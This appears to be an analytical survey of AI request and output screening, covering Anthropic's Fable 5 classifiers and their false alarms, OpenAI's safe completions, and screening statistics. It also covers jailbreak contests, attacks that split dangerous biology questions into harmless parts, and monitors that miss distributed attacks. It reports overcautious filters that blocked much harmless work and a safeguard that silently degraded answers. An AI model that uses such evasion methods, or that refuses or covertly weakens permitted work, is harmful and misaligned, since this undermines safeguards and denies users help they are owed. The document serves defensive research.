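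The reviewer needs to see the relevant facts when it judges an action. Zhou and colleagues interrupted agents on the last page before a booking and asked them whether to go ahead, which reduced dangerous bookings by only 5 to 12 percentage points. Agents answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of dangerous cases when the health warning was in the record they were looking at, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. A check that gathers the relevant pages before judging would probably catch more dangerous bookings but also stop some harmless ones.

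### When seeing the result changes the verdict

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that lets a language model judge a command's results while the harm can still be prevented. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's working environment, without network access. It then gives the model a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command read a password. If the model approves, the agent keeps the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the old state and tells the agent why.

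The test used 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task also has a version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same model judged the commands with different amounts of evidence.

| Evidence given to the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm (of 102) | Harmless twins blocked (of 102) |
|---|---|---|
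| Conversation and command | 18 | 63 |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 4 | 63 |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 8 | 1 |

This comparison uses the same judge throughout and changes only the information it is given, as Mishra and colleagues did with prompts and responses. Without any check, 73 of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The early judge prevented most of this harm, and when given a prediction of the effects, it prevented about as much as the judge that had seen the actual effects. But it could do so only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. Showing the judge the actual effects removed nearly all of those false alarms.

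In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. In another, the user asked for a database update that also deleted three tables. Wu and colleagues ran both tasks with Claude Code's auto mode, which allowed the commands because they were exactly what the user had requested. Caper blocked them because its reports showed the overwritten file and a database that had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then completed both tasks safely another way. The test of auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it is better evidence about judging a command from its text than about the accuracy of Anthropic's own system.

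A good judge is still necessary. When a weaker model received the observed effects, it blocked 5% of the harmless twins instead of 54%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25% to 33%.

Checking only after the command has really run can be worse than not checking at all. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves it to undo any mistakes. Of the tasks with hidden harm, 35% still ended badly, mostly because the agent never undid anything. On another benchmark, which includes password leaks that the agent can't undo, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, slightly more than the 19.7% without any check.

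The rehearsal adds only about half a second to an approved command, but it works only for effects that stay inside the copy. It can show that a program tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done. A program may also behave differently the second time, or do its damage only after a delay. For a payment, an email or a change to someone else's system, the check still has to rely on the command and whatever it can look up beforehand.

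## The record of deployed request screening

The researchers in these experiments could compare each verdict with a label. A company that screens live requests has no such labels, so it can easily count how often its filters are triggered but not how often they are right. Anthropic has described one case in unusual detail. In June 2026 it released a model, Claude Fable 5, with filters so broad that they interrupted many harmless requests.

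### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of approved organisations. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that stop it from answering some requests. Anthropic's launch announcement says these classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also lists the development of frontier language models, where the safeguard at first operated without notice to users.

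When a classifier stopped Fable 5 from answering in one of Anthropic's apps, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user. Developers who called Fable 5 from their own programs got a refusal with a stated reason unless they had turned on this fallback. A false alarm could therefore give an app user a slightly worse answer and leave a developer without the fallback with no answer.

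Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The share of requests that triggered them was probably lower, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, a 5% session rate would mean the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests. Real flags cluster, so a biologist might have encountered the fallback in nearly every session despite the low average.

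These figures don't measure prompt screening alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers act when a user asks for something potentially harmful or when the model produces something potentially harmful. The 5% combines both kinds of intervention, so it can't show how many the prompt triggered.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. A low threshold for blocking makes sense when missing a harmful request is far worse than blocking a harmless one, but Anthropic doesn't give the probabilities, or say how bad each kind of error would be, so the right size of the margin can't be calculated.

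For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the categories that the classifiers are meant to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
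| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, studying past attacks | Allow, though the margin causes some false alarms |

Waiting for the output would help with only some of these distinctions. A hired security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit and receive the same code. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed, and neither the prompt nor the output reliably contains that information. The output is more useful for screening requests to find software flaws. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but a user who asks it to check some code may not know what kind of flaw is there. How hard the flaw is to find becomes apparent only once the model has found it, so a check on the output has information that no prompt filter could have.

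In biology, Anthropic went further and blocked almost all requests at launch. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Harmless and harmful work can also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology. Anthropic chose to release the model sooner and accept the false alarms, and argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was much better than a refusal.

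### The August update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten its rules for which content to block so that they described harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and then produced new training data from the rules. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and help more with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

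The size of the cut roughly shows how imprecise the first classifier was. Of every 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, about 150 would remain. If the new classifier is right not to flag the other 850, at most 15% of the original fallbacks stopped something Anthropic still wants to stop. Many of those 150 probably also come from legitimate researchers, since Anthropic blocks whole fields of professional biology.

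Raising the threshold would also reduce fallbacks, but with more misses, so a drop in fallbacks doesn't prove that the classifier improved. Anthropic's account is plausible because clearer rules can reduce both kinds of error, as they did for the coding agents whose users stated what the agent was allowed to change. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it doesn't report the share of dangerous requests the classifier missed before or after the change.

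At the end of June, after researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic made them stricter by adding a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The filters were looser by September. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly's post on the blog of the software company Waxell, reports Anthropic's figure that the updated model, Fable 5.1, has about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's programming agent.

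### What users and testers lost

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback in the first week but got a normal answer a day later. It says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also describes the filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but says that using them is consistent with Anthropic's views on risk. It criticizes the hidden safeguard on language model development more sharply.

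The filters also interfered with independent tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects what several testing organisations found. How often the safeguards stepped in depended heavily on what people asked:

| Requests | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions, as reported by Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |
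| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a mixture of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

No single row gives a general error rate for the classifiers, because the rates also depend on who uses the service. For example, a service could halve its fallback rate by attracting more novelists and fewer chemists, without changing the filter.

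Vals AI's results show how much the fallback reduced the effect of false alarms. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The gap comes from refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of an ordinary science exam. A student using the app would hardly have noticed, but a developer without the fallback would have lost more than a third of the answers. On Vals AI's overall index, which includes less science, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

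The fallback looks worse on harder tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. The fallback may not account for the whole five-point gap, because the classifiers chose which tasks to divert, and those may have been harder than the rest.

A comparison on the same tasks avoids this problem. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share their weights. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, the affected tasks did not involve cybersecurity. The gap is a fairly clean measure of how much the filters hindered harmless users on that test, but it doesn't show how much they hindered harmful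 ones.

### Safe completions

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved away from the approach used in earlier models such as o3, which had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how that approach can fail. They asked o3 for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered fully when the request was phrased as a dry technical problem but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, though both versions asked for the same information.

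Safe-completion training rewards the model for what it writes instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. In the next stage, it writes responses to training prompts, and two other models grade each one. One gives a safety score s, from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for none. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, which can be high for a useful alternative as well as for a direct answer. The reward is their product:

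$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1, and a safe overview that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy permits. It no longer has to guess the intent behind an unclear request, because the overview is acceptable whether a student or an arsonist receives it. Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even questions that the policy would otherwise allow.

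Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they used refusals or safe completions. In the smaller model, safe completions made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

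Human reviewers, who did not have OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Share of answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the change in training greatly improved helpfulness and slightly improved safety. But on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than its counterpart by OpenAI's automated grading, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

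Biology is the closest point of comparison with Fable 5. On 620 biology prompts, the controlled pair were equally safe, and safe completions were about half a point more helpful. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer, an automated grader rated the potential harm moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. Yuan and colleagues warn that with refusals alone, a developer has to choose between blocking a subject such as virology altogether and risking dangerous detail. Anthropic chose something close to the first option for Fable 5. If a single serious failure could contribute to a catastrophe, making failures rarer and milder may still not be enough, and it is reasonable to add a filter that works regardless of how good the model's judgment is.

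OpenAI also still uses filters. The training changes what the model writes, and the company's checks on requests, finished images and past conversations catch some of the model's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of training a model, so their results can't show whether a prompt filter or an output filter works better.

### The answers nobody sees

Someone can grade the text of a safe completion, but when a service blocks a request, it never learns what the model would have written. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, learns whether its borrowers repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Burgess's parole study had the same gap because it covered only men the authorities had released.

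Let F be the share of requests that a filter blocks, q the share of blocked requests that would have received a harmful answer, and m the share of allowed requests that did receive one. The filter's recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{Fq}{Fq + (1-F)m}$$

The service knows F from its logs and can estimate m by reviewing answers. It can't observe q. Suppose a filter blocks 5,000 of a million requests, and reviewers find ten harmful answers among the rest. The same records are consistent with very different filters:

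| Blocked requests that would have got a harmful answer | Harmful answers prevented | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 33% | 0.50% |
| 2% | 100 | 91% | 0.49% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 99.6% | 0.25% |

All three services would report blocking 0.5% of requests. In the first two rows, that figure is close to the false positive rate, because harmful answers are so rare that nearly every block is a mistake. In the third row, it is double the false positive rate. It does not show how much harm the filter prevented in any row.

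Reviewers can still read a blocked request and judge whether it asks for something harmful. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false alarms. But a harmful request might have drawn a safe answer if it hadn't been blocked, as most harmful requests did in Mishra and colleagues' data.

When a request falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. The fallback prevents only the additional harm that Fable 5's answer would have caused, which may be large for an advanced exploit and zero for a textbook fact. The weaker model can also fail, and according to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

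A filter's mistakes can also become permanent if developers retrain it only on requests that the model answered, because those requests provide no evidence that the blocked ones were harmless. Somebody has to supply that evidence from outside the retraining data, as users did by publishing absurd examples and Anthropic's experts did by describing legitimate biology.

### Recovering the missing evidence

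A service can estimate q by having the main model answer a random sample of blocked requests in private, then judging the answers and deleting them. If 20 of 1,000 sampled answers were harmful, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. In the example above, the filter would then have prevented between 65 and 153 harmful answers, and its recall would be between about 87% and 94%. This result would rule out the first and third rows of the table.

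However, the judge has to be very accurate. One that wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers, like the AI judge in an audit described earlier, would add about 44 false labels to the 20 real ones, so people would need to check the flagged answers. The model's answers also vary, so sampling several per request gives a better estimate. A single private answer can't reproduce the conversation that might have followed, and for an agent, the service would have to run the proposed actions in an isolated copy of the system. The procedure also deliberately creates dangerous text, which the company must keep secure until it is deleted.

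OpenAI measured what share of rule-breaking images its prompt filter alone would have caught. The test used hostile prompts rather than a random sample of blocked traffic, so the results describe the filter's recall on those prompts, not in everyday use.

Developers can also run a new classifier silently before letting it block requests. Every request gets its usual answer, and developers can compare the classifier's flags with the outcomes. This suits an update to a working filter better than the launch of a model that might help someone build a weapon. A service could also release a small random share of the requests in the safety margin, though few people would accept this for requests about nerve agents. If the service released one in 100, each released request would count as 100 in the estimates.

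Mythos 5 is another possible source of evidence, because it answers many requests that Fable 5 would divert. Anthropic could run Fable 5's classifiers on Mythos 5 conversations to measure how often they flag legitimate professional work. This would reveal much less about recall, because Anthropic vets Mythos users and few are likely to be criminals.

Misses are easier to study than wrongful blocks because the service has the responses to the requests it let through. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, a short added instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation, including whether it involves a harmful request, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation.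 Although the assessment comes after the response, much of it concerns the harmfulness of the request.

On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier is also an AI, misuse that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss. A 1% false positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, which is too many for automatic blocking but manageable if reviewers start with the highest priorities. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. Judgments made after the model answers are therefore already helping to correct earlier ones, but only for requests that were answered.

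### Where screening stands in late 2026

The arrangement that began with Fable 5 has continued despite the complaints. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, the two current models are again the same underlying model, and Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Organisations doing defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, which Anthropic recently expanded. Verification establishes who is asking before the first request, which is information the classifiers lack in the high-risk dual-use category. It requires paperwork from the user and some trust from Anthropic.

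OpenAI's comparison of safe completions with refusals dates from GPT-5, but its current model is GPT-6.2. Yuan and colleagues thought stronger models learn safe completion especially well, because GPT-5's advantage over o3 was larger than the advantage in their controlled pair of smaller models. If so, GPT-6.2 should be even better at keeping its answers within the policy. But it can also give more dangerous help when it fails, so we can't tell from the GPT-5 results how much separate screening it needs.

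## What happens when people try to get past the score

Most of the tests described so far used a fixed set of requests. On a live service, someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, or learn from other people what works. A filter that caught 95% of dangerous requests last month may therefore catch far fewer next month, even if nobody changes it.

### A game with two moves

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that chooses students partly by how many books their parents own. The number of books predicts success well until parents learn the rule and collect books nobody reads.

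In their model, a player called Jury moves first and publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each case. A second player, Contestant, then sees the rule and can change a case x into a different case y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant scores 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection. Turning a rejection into an acceptance therefore gains 2, and Contestant does it only if c(x, y) is less than 2. Jury's score is the probability that its verdict on the altered case matches the right verdict on the original:

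$$P\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big]$$

Here h(x) is the correct verdict on x, and Δ(x) is what Contestant changes x into. Jury's best rule is the one that works best after people have responded to it, which may not be the most accurate rule for unaltered cases.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a numerical example. Candidates who score at least 50 are qualified, so a cut-off of 50 is perfect if nobody games it. But if candidates are willing to add up to two points to get in, unqualified candidates with 48 or 49 will raise their scores to 50. A cut-off of 52 makes the rule perfect again, because only qualified candidates will reach it. However, candidates with 50 or 51 must then raise their scores to get in, even though they were already qualified.

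The same thing can happen with danger scores. Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores 80 or more, and 90 of 100 dangerous requests score that high. If attackers can take up to ten points off by rewording, and 40 of the 90 score between 80 and 89, those 40 get through and recall falls from 90% to 50%. Blocking everything from 70 upward brings recall back to 90%, but it also blocks all the harmless requests between 70 and 79. Qualified candidates could make an extra effort and still get in, but most honest users of a chatbot wouldn't know how to reword a request to get past the filter, or that they needed to.

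A classifier does best by relying on features that take a lot of effort or sacrifice to fake. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who can remove a link to malicious software, but whose message is then much less useful to them. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using only a rough estimate of how much a spammer would lose by making each change. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. For some ways of measuring that loss, though, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard).

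An attacker can easily reword a prompt, but the answer has to contain the information the attacker wants. This gives judgments that use the output an advantage that tests on ordinary traffic don't measure. An attacker can ask the model to disguise the answer, but this may make the answer less accurate.

### Faking on psychological tests

People also game psychological tests, for example by exaggerating symptoms to get compensation. Questionnaires such as the MMPI-2, a later version of the MMPI, therefore include validity scales, which measure signs of faking instead of illness. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* (McMahon, Craig and Cameron, 2025) explains that the most successful validity scales count symptoms that genuine patients rarely report. People who fake tend to claim too many symptoms and unusual ones.

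Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis of 99 studies with 19,536 people. Teaching people about the disorder they were faking didn't help them escape detection, but teaching them about the validity scales did. The F scale, which counts symptoms rare in the general population, lost 40% of its power to separate fakers from honest people. The Fp scale, which counts symptoms rare even among psychiatric patients, lost only about 10%.

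| Scale | Gap between uncoached fakers and honest people | Gap after coaching on detection |
|---|---|---|
| F | about 2.0 standard deviations | 1.19 |
| Fp | about 1.4 standard deviations | 1.29 |

The uncoached figures are inferred from the reported reductions. Anyone who chose a scale by testing it on uncoached fakers would have picked F, even though F is no better than Fp against people who know how it works. The ranking of guard models could change in the same way, so their ranking on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence of which one will perform best under attack.

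Research on faked memory loss has had similar results. According to *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, people who knew only the symptoms were fairly easy to detect, while those who also had hints about the tests often went undetected. *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests* cites a meta-analysis in which warning people that the test could detect faking reduced faking by about 30% on average.

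Practice alone may not make people better at faking. McMahon and colleagues had 40 uninjured people take four telephone interviews each and pretend in two of them to have a work injury. Their faked scores were about the same both times. But because the researchers had not yet set a cut-off, participants could not learn whether their first attempt had worked, whereas a chatbot user usually finds out within seconds.

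### Twenty tries

If a filter catches a share r of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

$$1 - r^n$$

With r = 0.95 and n = 20, this is 64%.

| Share of attempts caught | Chance of a success in 20 tries | In 100 tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% | 14 |
| 99% | 18% | 63% | 69 |
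| 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 693 |

Raising recall from 95% to 99% means an attacker needs about five times as many attempts to get past the score, which may not matter much if a program writes them.

Tracking each account's history can help more. If the service closes an account after three blocks, an attacker facing the 95% filter has only a 14% chance of success before losing it. Seven accounts bring the chance back to 66%, so the rule works only if new accounts are hard to get. Honest users can also lose their accounts. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 76% chance of at least three false alarms. With a rate of 0.05%, the chance is about 1.4%. A service could instead look at the pattern of requests, since twenty rewordings of one refused question are much more suspicious than three unrelated flags over a year.

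The 64% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose 5% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest have one that never does. The filter still catches 95% of attempts, but a randomly chosen attacker has only a 5% chance of getting past it in 20 tries. If attackers learn from each refusal, their chance can be higher than 64%.

The number of attempts needed to get past a defence seems to vary widely between teams. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest, teams tried to get hidden instructions past several defences. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed 89 submissions on average before their first success, and those that beat a language model acting as judge needed 506. The standard deviations were 426 and 948. They would have been about equal to the averages if every submission had the same independent chance of success. Some teams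 apparently found a weakness quickly, while others tried hundreds of variations that didn't work. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded.

Successful methods spread from one person to another, so someone can start with an attack that took another person many tries to find. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked each other's AI defences. Players reused the text of an attack on someone else within a week 10.0% of the time if it had succeeded against them, compared with 0.72% if it had failed. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the attack's text and popularity.

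In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer many different harmful requests. Computer Weekly reports that AISI had found a way past every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The time needed to find a way past a system is more informative about determined attackers than the share of attempts blocked, because someone with a reliable method no longer needs luck.

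### Judging the request and the answer together

Anthropic ran the closest test of how the stage at which danger is judged matters under attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) offered people up to $35,000 to get past a series of safeguards. The attackers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when a method worked on more than five questions. An answer counted if AI graders gave it at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer.

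| Safeguard | Serious failures | Attackers' queries | Failures per million queries | Computing used (first system = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the output with its input | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
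| Final system: a linear probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first two rows are the most relevant. When one classifier read the answer together with the request, the failure rate fell by about half and the service refused fewer ordinary requests. Attacks that hid a request from the input check often became detectable once the model began to answer. Disguised answers were also easier to recognise when read alongside the request. These results fit the condition in Good's argument that a judge that decides later should keep the earlier evidence.

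However, the counts are small. If both safeguards were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, a split at least this favourable to the combined classifier would happen about a quarter of the time. The evidence is probably even weaker than that, because one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. Together, the three systems that read the input and output jointly had eight failures in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce an advantage this large less than 5% of the time. But Cunningham and colleagues changed half the questions and the reward scheme between tests.

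Cunningham and colleagues also changed the model being protected, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the separate checks to Claude Opus 4 with the combined classifier. They don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The combined classifier was also larger than the old output check, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

Both safeguards checked the prompt before the model answered and then checked the answer as it appeared. The comparison is therefore between checking the answer with and without the request, and it can't show how well a prompt filter alone would have done.

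Disguising requests had a drawback for attackers, as in the game between Jury and Contestant. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level science questions using two methods that hid the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Someone who gets past the filter this way may receive wrong instructions without knowing it. But the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

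Testers attacked the final system for about 1,700 hours and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. None of them found a method that worked on all eight questions. The system's linear probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their two scores to decide what to block. The two scores were less correlated on attacks than those of two ordinary classifiers, which helps explain why the probe and classifier work well together. In a month of trials on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version it published.

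These results are impressive, but they cover only what people found within one reward programme. Nobody in that programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system in the third row either, but experts outside it found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that ordinary software bugs could let attacks through, and a more accurate classifier doesn't fix those bugs.

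### Dangerous tasks in harmless pieces

Someone can also split a dangerous task into requests that are each harmless on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models at every stage of applying for jobs under false identities. Drafting a cover letter or preparing for an interview is normal, so neither the request nor the answer would look suspicious.

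Brown and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split each question, sent the parts to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it answered about half correctly. The best of the other attacks reached 18.7%. Guessing alone would get some questions right, so these figures overstate how much useful knowledge the attacker gained.

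Llama Guard 3 had difficulty telling the parts of harmful questions from parts of harmless ones, with an AUROC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. Brown and colleagues tested classifiers on prompts, but waiting for the replies would probably not have helped much, because each reply is also harmless by itself.

Brown and colleagues had a classifier keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and judge them together. This raised the AUROC of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so using the history well seems to require a more capable model. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in many harmless questions. They could also spread the work over several accounts, which this defence can't connect.

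*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes catching attacks spread across accounts with a monitor that groups related conversations. When a group becomes suspicious enough, a language model reviews its conversations together. The researchers tested the monitor by hiding attacks among simulated conversations with coding agents. A real service would also have to decide how much of its users' activity it is willing to link.

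Detecting a divided task is easier when all of it happens in one conversation, but the warning may come at the wrong time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor versions on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on divided tasks. They then counted a warning as correct only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In divided tasks this window was typically ten messages long, and every monitor did poorly at giving its first warning within it.

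A warning before the window interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong, and a warning after it comes too late to prevent the data theft. Pramod and colleagues also let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far more than a service could block automatically. High accuracy on complete transcripts is therefore useful mainly for investigations and much less for stopping an attack in progress.

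### Stricter filters and hidden ones

A single bypass can lead to every user losing access to a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's release in June 2026, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations in late June and Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

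According to Anthropic, the bypass had only got Fable 5 to find software flaws that weaker models could also find and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce. The company considers this a breach of the safety margin rather than of the core protections. The margin works like the higher cut-off of 52 in the admissions example. An attacker who gets slightly past it can get answers to requests that Anthropic blocks only as a precaution, while honest users are refused those answers all the time.

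The stricter classifier that Anthropic added in response blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also produces more false alarms. Anthropic already knew about that technique, so the 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier will block new ones. Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak as less serious if it needs many retries, adds little to what other tools can already do, works for few tasks or is hard to discover.

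A service can also try to keep attackers from learning whether they have succeeded. At launch, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some requests about developing frontier language models and did not tell the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism from researchers and developers, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible and use the same fallback to a weaker model as it did for biology and cybersecurity.

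*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, while a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and released quickly with very few false positives. This makes sense in the two-move game, because a rule needs no safety margin if nobody adapts to it. Hidden filtering also denies people the feedback that makes repeated attempts useful.

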